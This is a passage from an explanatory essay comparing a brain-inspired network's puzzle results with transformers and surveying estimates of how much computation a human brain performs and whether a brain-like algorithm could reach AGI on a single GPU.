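| Vakde's transformer | 44% (public puzzles) | 0.17 cents, including training |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% (public puzzles) | about 3 cents at $3 an hour, including training |

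Even at the higher figure, BDH-CQ still costs only about 0.9 cents per correct answer, compared with 2.2 cents for DeepSeek's model. But paying for repeated attempts wouldn't let it catch up in the number of puzzles solved, because it gives the same answers each time. Vakde's transformer solves more puzzles than BDH-CQ, but unlike BDH-CQ, it has to be trained on the worked examples from each new set of puzzles. Which of the two costs less depends on which of Pathway's figures is right.

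Whether the test puzzles are public or hidden also matters. HRM scored nine points lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones, though ARC Prize notes that the two sets may differ in difficulty. BDH-CQ's score is for public puzzles, which have been online for years.

BDH-CQ was built for these puzzles, while Luna can also write code and answer questions about tax. BDH-CQ was trained on data from five public collections of ARC-style puzzles and a private one. One of those collections, ConceptARC, was later used as a test, so BDH-CQ's score of about 60% on it is weak evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules. LLM developers rarely disclose their training data, which may also include ARC-style puzzles.

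The score is probably right. Two of the paper's co-authors, from Bielik AI and New York University, reproduced it without access to the weights. Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, told Live Science that he had also replicated it, and that it shows architecture can drive the next leap in AI reasoning. But replicating the score doesn't establish that the architecture produced it.

Pathway's own tests show that some of BDH-CQ's skills are narrow. Given examples of sorting up to four bars by length, it sorted five bars almost perfectly but eight bars in only 1 of 24 attempts. In another test, the number of markers in a grid specified how far to move a shape. BDH-CQ solved 12 of 40 puzzles when the examples included the puzzle's number of markers and none of 120 when they didn't, even if the missing number lay between two that were included. Similarly, the network in Marcus's example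 learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones. Puzzles that combine two panels, like the one at the start of this section, were among the hardest for BDH-CQ, which solved about 10% of them.

### How to test a brain-like part

The fact that a network is brain-inspired doesn't show which part of it produced its score. HRM had a planning hierarchy, a training shortcut, a refinement loop and a million altered puzzles, and the first two turned out to matter least or to do harm. Engdahl and colleagues report no test that separates the effects of BDH-CQ's parts, and outsiders can't easily run one because Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret.

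The most informative control would be an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters as BDH-CQ, the same training puzzles, the same method of proposing and ranking answers, and the same amount of computation, which ARC Prize's comparison didn't equalise. The transformer should be tested with and without a refinement loop. If the version with the loop did as well as BDH-CQ, the strengthening connections wouldn't be the reason for BDH-CQ's score. Scrambling a fly's connectome similarly tests whether its specific wiring matters.

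The comparison would be fair only if both networks were tuned equally, since developers usually put far more effort into their own design than into the one they compare it with. Researchers should also train each network several times from different random starting weights, because a three-point gap could be luck. To compare efficiency, they should count operations, including those used in training, rather than dollars, and compare systems at the same accuracy.

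Success on a much wider range of material would be stronger evidence than another puzzle score. HRM's developers have since built HRM-Text, a language model with a billion parameters, and Engdahl and colleagues say it has strong results in reading and mathematics. Pathway plans to expand BDH to 600 billion parameters and build an LLM with it. Comparing each model with an ordinary transformer trained on the same text with the same computation would show whether either design saves computation outside puzzles.

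## How much computation does a human brain perform?

People who expect AGI to need little computation often point to the brain. To judge how little, we need an estimate of how much a brain computes, and published estimates differ enormously. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that treats neurons in groups to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that tracks individual molecules.

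To do what a brain does, a computer needs to simulate only the details that affect what the person says, decides or learns, and nobody knows which those are. For example, if a one-millisecond gap between two spikes reaching a neuron changes what the person does, the simulation has to update about 1,000 times a second. If only the number of spikes in each tenth of a second matters, ten updates a second are enough.

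Better data may not be enough to settle how much computation the brain performs. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything, and still couldn't work out how it processed information. Researchers published a wiring map of a tiny worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but by 2020 nobody had a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

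Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asks the more manageable question of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is made of steel. One could work out how many bricks would do the job of all the steel, and that number would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

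### Counting spikes

Carlsmith wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and gives most weight to what it calls the mechanistic method. This estimates the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

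Every spike uses energy, which limits how often neurons can fire on average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and he put the true average in the cortex at 0.16. Estimates from recordings are often higher, partly because electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Several older estimates assumed an average near 100, a rate that some neurons can exceed.

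When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can model this with one addition, or 1 FLOP. In a real synapse, the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model this. Carlsmith's high estimate of 100 FLOP covers this and leaves some room for other complications.

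| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

This assumes that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update.

### Firing, learning and other signals

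A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to do this calculation at every moment, whether or not a spike has arrived. The cost depends on how much of the neuron's biology it includes:

| Model of a neuron | Cost for one neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in an artificial network | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
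| Izhikevich model, which imitates many known firing patterns | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks that a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models have predicted real neurons' spikes fairly well. That evidence is limited because many of the experiments used neurons in a dish, and some injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the branches where signals normally arrive.

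A simple Hebbian learning rule takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update, and slower changes, such as growing a new synapse, are too rare to add much. Carlsmith therefore expects 1 to 100 FLOP per spike to cover learning too, though this is one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

The brain also has signals other than spikes. Neurons release peptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect whole groups of cells, but it may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's other cells, also seem to process some information. They are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy. Most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, so Carlsmith doubts that they would raise the total much, and the estimate stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

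### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye that begins the processing of an image. About a million nerve fibres carry its results to the rest of the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on edges or movement in one patch of the scene, that a robot-vision program needs about 100 calculations to do the same, and that ten updates a second are enough:

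1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Scaling up the retina's computation by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Newer estimates are based on neural networks that predict the retina's spikes. Running these networks for a whole retina would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for a brain. Carlsmith treats these figures as weak evidence, because the networks may be much larger than they need to be. One network uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to an image of 50 by 50 pixels, while an image classifier can sort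 ten much larger images a second into a thousand categories with half as much computation.

The classifier could also be the starting point for an estimate, since the visual cortex classifies pictures too. But nobody knows what share of the visual cortex's work this task makes up. Suppose the visual cortex does a fifth of the brain's computing. If classifying pictures is 1% of its work, the brain needs 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and if it is 0.01%, the brain needs 5 × 10^14. Carlsmith treats such comparisons as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

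### Energy and communication

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (Sandberg gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, but uses an energy per bit that is too low for body temperature.) If each FLOP of useful work means erasing at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

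The real figure is probably far lower, because brains run nowhere near this limit. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10 to 100 billion times as much energy as k × T. Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that much of the energy in a nerve fibre goes into moving a signal from one place to another without erasing any information. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive but thinks it unlikely that matching a brain would take more computation than the limit allows.

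The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast information moves between its parts. The research group AI Impacts estimated that signals cross the brain's connections between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 times per second. In a handful of supercomputers, it found about one such crossing for every 600 FLOP. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But there is little reason to expect the same ratio, because supercomputers are built for heavy arithmetic at each processor, while a synapse may do little more than one addition. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and hasn't vetted the numbers.

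### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are personal judgements in a field with no consensus. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates more convincing than those for higher ones. For instance, the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons may vary in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be able to track ten numbers instead of thousands of cells.

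A single H100 can do nearly that much arithmetic. To match a brain, it would also need enough memory, fast enough access to that memory, and software that perhaps nobody knows how to write.

### Running a program or simulating every transistor

Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method and revises it downwards:

1. The brain probably has about 10^14 synapses. The figure of 10^15 seems to come from an unexplained number in a talk and from rounding up several quantities at once. It also treats all neurons as if they had as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex.
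2. The average rate is probably nearer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1. To be cautious, Byrnes allows 10^13 to 10^14 spikes reaching synapses each second in the whole brain.
3. One FLOP per spike is enough. On one account of what a neuron's branches do, they mostly check whether certain inputs arrive together, which could take much less than 1 FLOP.
4. A program that used the brain's learning algorithm directly would need perhaps a hundredth of the computation of one that simulated neurons.
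5. Some of the brain's computing, such as the processing of smells, is irrelevant to AGI. Evolution has also had little time to adapt brains to science.

The first three steps already bring the total down to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Byrnes keeps the other two as a safety margin and calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound.

The fourth step is the largest, and Byrnes admits that he does not justify its size. He argues for the step by analogy. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Both methods give the right answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower. Byrnes later added a real example. In 2011 a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a Super Nintendo exactly, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz. Less exact imitations had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz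 PCs in the 1990s.

Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with the V100, an older Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

These examples show that simulating a machine's parts can waste a vast amount of computation, but they may not apply well to brains. Engineers design digital chips so that only two states of a transistor matter, on and off. Rosa Cao, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, observed that a program can therefore safely ignore everything else about the voltage. Neurons evolved without that constraint, so some of their untidy details may be useful. Even if a shortcut exists, no one can use it without knowing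 what algorithm the neurons are running.

### How much can one neuron compute?

Byrnes's figure averages at most 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Some evidence suggests that a single neuron does far more computation. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to reproduce, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A hundred billion neurons modeled this way would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range.

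Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are channels in the neuron's branches that respond to both voltage and chemical signals and have unusually long-lasting effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could predict its behavior.

The result has a serious weakness as an estimate of the brain's computation, because a system can be hard to predict without doing anything useful. A hurricane, for example, may be hard to forecast even with a supercomputer, but it can't do the supercomputer's work. A good test, proposed by Beniaguev and colleagues, would be to teach a real cortical neuron a task that their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn such a task.

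A much smaller network may also be enough, as the researchers expected. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 parameters, using a design closer to a real neuron's. If each parameter requires 2 FLOP every millisecond, the whole brain would need about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is a thousandth of the earlier figure but still 20 times the top of the mechanistic range.

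There is also a general reason to think that a neuron's branches can't add very much computation. They form a tree, so they can't all exchange signals with one another, which would take many more FLOP. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and applying a simple function takes 10. A model without branches adds up the inputs and applies the function to the total, so each update takes 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply a function of their own, and the cell body then combines the results in the same way, the neuron can compute more complex functions, but an update takes only 1,120 FLOP.

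The compute estimate depends more on how often the model has to update the branches than on how many branches there are. With ten branches each, 100 billion neurons would need about 10^17 FLOP/s at 1,000 updates a second and about 10^15 FLOP/s at ten. Byrnes's bound of 10^14 FLOP/s therefore holds only if the branches need very few updates or an algorithm can do without the branches.

### How much does a brain remember?

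A computer could be fast enough to match a brain and still have too little memory. The brain's 10^14 synapses might seem to determine how much memory is needed. One study found that a synapse's strength can carry at least 4.7 bits, which would come to about 60 terabytes for the whole brain.

Byrnes first estimated that an adult has learned only about 10 gigabytes of information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The estimate compares people with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020:

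1. GPT-3 would probably fit into about 100 gigabytes after compression.
2. It holds perhaps 100 times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person, so a person's share is about 1 gigabyte.
3. Roughly 10% of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes.

As a check, 10 gigabytes is what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

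If this is right, most synapses must store duplicate information or do something other than store information. Byrnes gives the example of detecting edges. An artificial network can use one set of weights for every part of an image, but each patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn to detect edges for itself. Similarly, a fact used in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

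In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books might compress to about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also learned phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows what else he stored. The new figure is more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the gaming GPU that Byrnes thinks could run AGI. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to that view, because the earlier argument left some room for error.

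Byrnes also accepted that a learner may need much more capacity than its useful knowledge takes up. It could use the spare capacity to track a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them. That would help explain why developers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the computing needs of AGI, objected that compressing memory increases the computation needed, at least as Byrnes understood him. A reader's comment on the essay gives the example of a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but a program has to run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes up much more space, but the program can go almost straight to the right entry. If the brain is more like the table, compressing it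 into 100 gigabytes could raise the computation well above 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes replied that if the brain were trading space for speed, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. If 10% of the cortex handles language and similar knowledge, a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, and the whole cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s, then one thought uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP. Byrnes estimated that running GPT-3 on one token and working out the corrections would take 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. The usual rule of thumb gives about 10^12 FLOP, so GPT-3's advantage is closer to threefold.

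Even that assumes that one token equals one thought and that the brain actually runs at Byrnes's upper bound. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the brain would come out ahead. The comparison therefore can't rule out Cannell's objection, and 100 gigabytes is a safer estimate of what a person knows than of the memory a machine would need.

### Twenty years of computation

Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so multiplying each estimate by that number gives the total computation a brain performs from birth to age 20. This includes computation during action and sleep, but not the evolution that produced the brain. For comparison, training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

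| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^25 |
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 |
| AI Impacts, communication method | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Networks that predict the retina's spikes, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | 6 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^28 |
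| Spieler and colleagues' neuron, scaled up | 2 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^27 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' neuron, scaled up | 2 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^30 |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^30 |

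## Could a brain-like algorithm reach AGI with far less computation?

At Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in its first 20 years, roughly 1/600 of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A computer that learned the way a brain does might therefore reach human-level ability with far less computation than an LLM could. Byrnes has made the most detailed case for this, and thinks about one gaming GPU would be enough.

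### The one-GPU argument

Byrnes makes the argument in pieces across several essays. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The human brain invents sciences and founds companies, so some algorithm can do these things, even though nobody knows yet what it is.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple. The instructions for building a brain fit into the genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The same design then invented farming, computers and rockets, which it can't have evolved to do.
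3. Programmers can write this algorithm without copying neurons. They need to understand what the cortex does and why that is useful, but not how every cell contributes.
4. Running the algorithm takes at most about 10^14 FLOP/s, and everything an adult has learned fits into about 100 gigabytes.
5. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU from 2022, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One of these is therefore about enough to run a human-level AGI at human speed.
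6. People learn while they live, so growing up for 20 years takes only about 20 times as much computation as one year of adult work. If the machine learns in the same way, the GPU that runs it can also train it.

Byrnes illustrates the third step in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* with a circuit of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crustaceans. Biologists have mapped its connections and still can't fully explain how it works. But the circuit produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can generate with a single line of code.

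The example works because biologists know what the circuit is for. Nobody has a comparable description of the cortex. Byrnes himself points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and that the simulations built on those theories are toys. He calls his belief that we already vaguely understand the cortex a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

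In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (January 2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. He gave 85% to a weaker claim, that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. "Human-level" here means as good at inventing science as John von Neumann. Both figures are for running AGI rather than training it, and assume that people already know how to build it and have spent about three years making it efficient. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 3,600 RTX 4090s, for a test of human parity that Byrnes considered much easier.

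In 2025, Byrnes wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that the next kind of AI would reach human level from a random start with 1,000 times less training compute than LLMs were using in 2022. He doesn't defend the number there and refers readers to the 2023 essay.

### Checking the arithmetic

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so an RTX 4090 running at its peak does 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year and 5 × 10^22 in 20 years. The LLM Byrnes has in mind is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, mostly in 2022, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22.

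In 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's. Developers disclose little, but backslashN writes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest ones may well have used more.

| Training | FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 at peak speed |
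|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's 2025 claim for AGI | 2 × 10^22 | 8 years |
| 20 years of one RTX 4090 | 5 × 10^22 | 20 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 7,600 years |
| Most Claude models of 2026, at most | 10^26 | 38,000 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 190,000 years |

Twenty years of one gaming GPU is thus about a 400th of GPT-4's training and a 10,000th of Grok 4's.

A brain running at 10^14 FLOP/s would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP in only about six years. The 1,000-fold claim therefore assumes that the machine can reach adult ability with a third of the computation that Byrnes allows a person over 20 years. This is a modest assumption, because 10^14 FLOP/s is meant as an upper bound.

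The training schedule is harder to meet. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks, and assumes that the machine will learn at least 100 times as fast as people do. The speed-up would come from faster hardware, gathering many experiences in parallel, and not wasting time as people do. He thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, since a single gaming GPU might need many months. At peak speed, ten H100s could do 20 years of a brain's computation in about 73 days, so finishing in two weeks would require an algorithm that needs only about a fifth as much computation.

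Faster hardware and parallel copies reduce the time needed but not the number of operations. Parallel copies may also help less than Byrnes hopes. He argued against imitation learning on the grounds that a student's ideas build on one another in order, which also means that a hundred copies can't each learn a hundredth of linear algebra.

A GPU also has to fetch numbers from memory, and an RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second. Byrnes once thought that an adult's knowledge came to 10 gigabytes, which the card could read in full 100 times a second. If it came to 100 gigabytes, a card with the same speed and enough memory could read it all ten times a second. Byrnes adds that people don't search their whole memory for every thought. Someone may look at a painting and not notice that it resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions it. A machine could leave most of its memory unread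 in the same way.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell starts from the same rate of synaptic events as Byrnes, 10^14 a second, but estimates that far more computation is needed. GPUs are fast at multiplying whole grids of numbers, including numbers that don't matter. Only a few synapses are active at any moment, so Cannell thinks a GPU might need 10^16 FLOP/s to match the brain. Over 32 years of learning, and allowing for slow memory, he estimates 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. The bottom of that range is 50 times Byrnes's figure for training, and the top is as much as a frontier LLM uses.

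The two differ by a factor of up to 100, the same factor that Byrnes allows for using the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. If a programmer could rewrite the algorithm to suit a GPU, Cannell's penalty would mostly disappear. But Byrnes's factor of 100 is only a guess.

### A home computer from 1995

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of AGI, thinks AGI could need far less computation. Byrnes quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky also wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a 1995 home computer, though that might take a hundred or a thousand years. A 1995 computer did roughly 10^8 operations a second, about a millionth of what an RTX 4090 does.

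The 286 is too slow to process television-quality video in real time. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second has about 9 million pixels a second, and early 286s ran at around 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second, which leaves about one cycle for each pixel. The chip can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes doubts that this can hold enough knowledge for human-level ability in a world as complicated as ours.

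Byrnes knew of no written justification for these claims, but Cannell quotes two general arguments from Yudkowsky that brains are inefficient. One is that a brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires. This argument concerns the energy used per operation, so it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed. Cannell adds that cutting energy use by a factor of a million would leave each synaptic event with less energy than ordinary circuits need to work reliably.

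Yudkowsky's other argument is that a chip can do a billion steps one after another in a second, while a neuron can do only about 100, so some tasks must take much less computation on a chip. Cannell answers that a chip working strictly one step at a time leaves nearly all of its transistors idle. Modern AI runs on GPUs because they do many operations at once. Yudkowsky is probably right that some tasks take less computation when done in sequence, but we can't estimate from this how much computation general intelligence would need.

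Chess gives his view some support. Paul Christiano has observed that superhuman chess takes a much smaller "brain" than an insect's. Byrnes checked this roughly and found that a network with under 50 million parameters can play at that level, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thinks a mind the size of a crow's, but designed for science, could conceivably outdo people at it. But training AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, took 5,000 specialised chips, and, as Cannell points out, it passed human players at Go only after many more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

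### Training compared with running

The last step of Byrnes's argument depends on how many times more computation it takes to train a mind than to run it for a year. For a 20-year-old engineer, the ratio is about 20. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that it might be "several hundred million" for AI. If a machine runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and the ratio is 300 million, training would take about 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much as Grok 4 took.

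Byrnes says he has no great explanation for this gap. For LLMs, the rule of thumb shows where the ratio comes from. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token and running takes about 2, so the size of the model cancels out:

training ÷ one year of running = 3 × training tokens ÷ tokens processed in a year

Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 10 tokens a second, it would process about 320 million in a year, which makes the ratio roughly 150,000. Karnofsky seems to extrapolate to much larger models, which would need more data. To bring Llama's ratio down to 20, Meta would have had to train it on only 2 billion tokens, about 1/7,400 of what it used. The gap therefore comes mainly from how much experience each kind of learner needs.

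Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has suggested that people die long before their brains have had as much training as a network that large should get. In 2022 DeepMind researchers worked out how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. Their result, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained, comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as a parameter, a brain should train on 2 × 10^15 tokens. At one token every 0.3 seconds, Byrnes's guess for the length of a thought, this would take about 19 million years.

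Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is the main explanation. He argues that the brain's memory may be much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills often level off long before they die, and that there is little reason to expect a rule about transformers to hold for the cortex. But even if the brain has the capacity of only 100 billion parameters, the same rule gives 19,000 years, about a thousand times as long as a childhood. Something else must allow people to learn so fast, perhaps a head start from evolution.

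### Did evolution do the pre-training?

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biology in 2020 to forecast how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the world. Her "lifetime anchor" is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32, which she put at about 10^24 FLOP. Her "evolution anchor" is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP, or 200 trillion times the largest known training run.

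Byrnes relies on a low version of the lifetime anchor. The objection is that a newborn's brain is already the product of a very long training run. Childhood would then be like the short final stage of an LLM's training, and counting only childhood would leave out nearly all of the computation.

The best reply is that the genome is too small for evolution to have set the strength of each connection in the brain, as pre-training sets an LLM's weights. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each of which can carry 2 bits, so it holds at most about 775 megabytes, or one bit for every 16,000 of the brain's synapses. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, stored at 2 bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes, a thousand times as much. Evolution can only have passed on something more compact, such as a layout, rules for learning and a set of rewards.

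A short message can still take a lot of searching to find. Someone who doesn't know a safe's six-digit combination might have to try a million possibilities. If just 1% of the genome's capacity held design details that matter for intelligence, that would be nearly 8 megabytes, or about 200,000 lines of code, and each line might have taken evolution a great many trials.

Byrnes expects much less than this to matter. He thinks the design of the cortex depends on some finely tuned settings, but a small team could find them by trial and error. The team could also draw on the neuroscience literature, which he estimates at 100,000 papers and which evolution didn't have. He is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. If an inborn reaction helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, there would be no simple reason behind it for a programmer to copy. Byrnes doesn't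 think AGI needs our complicated social instincts. But if Marblestone is right that much of the brain's advantage comes from its inborn rewards, the hardest part of the brain to copy may also be one of the most useful.

The genome's size is good evidence against treating evolution as literal pre-training, but it doesn't show that a good learning algorithm can be found with little computation. The trial and error that Byrnes expects would add to the 2 × 10^22 FLOP for the final run.

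Cannell instead cites evolution as evidence that a dramatically better design than the brain's is unlikely to exist. Distant branches of the animal kingdom evolved similar neural circuits, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. This argument is stronger against Yudkowsky than against Byrnes, whose view requires an algorithm better than LLMs but not better than the brain.

### Would the first version be efficient?

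In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that people will have a worse version of the brain-like algorithm before they have the complete one, and that this version will probably first become useful on a huge cluster of chips, perhaps in combination with an LLM. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a large cluster will have trained a system that can automate large parts of AI research.

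He suggests that early versions might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime, and that closing this gap would take a while. On Byrnes's figures, such a version would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data centre at the end of 2025 could have done at least six runs of that size a month. If early versions do need this much computation, a few rich companies could train the first brain-like AGI, but a hobbyist couldn't.

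Greenblatt also uses LLMs as an example of how a simple algorithm can take a long time to perfect. One could explain their core in a 30-page guide, but it took years of research to get from the core idea to today's models.

Byrnes replies that researchers will remove most of the waste while the new approach still looks unimportant, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run when a few months of work on the code would make it much faster. He adds that far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a start-up might well find the algorithm first and make it work with the hardware it has. Byrnes had already listed a concern similar to Greenblatt's in 2023, as the most likely way for his estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. Researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain a vast amount of computation, make up for it with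 brute force, and not discover it for years.

### What past changes of architecture saved

The history of language models gives some idea of how much a new design can reduce computation. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks. The best-known kind, the LSTM, reads one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer relates all the tokens in its window to one another. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023. The uncertainty range is 2 to 22 months, but the central estimate implies a 22,000-fold reduction over the period.

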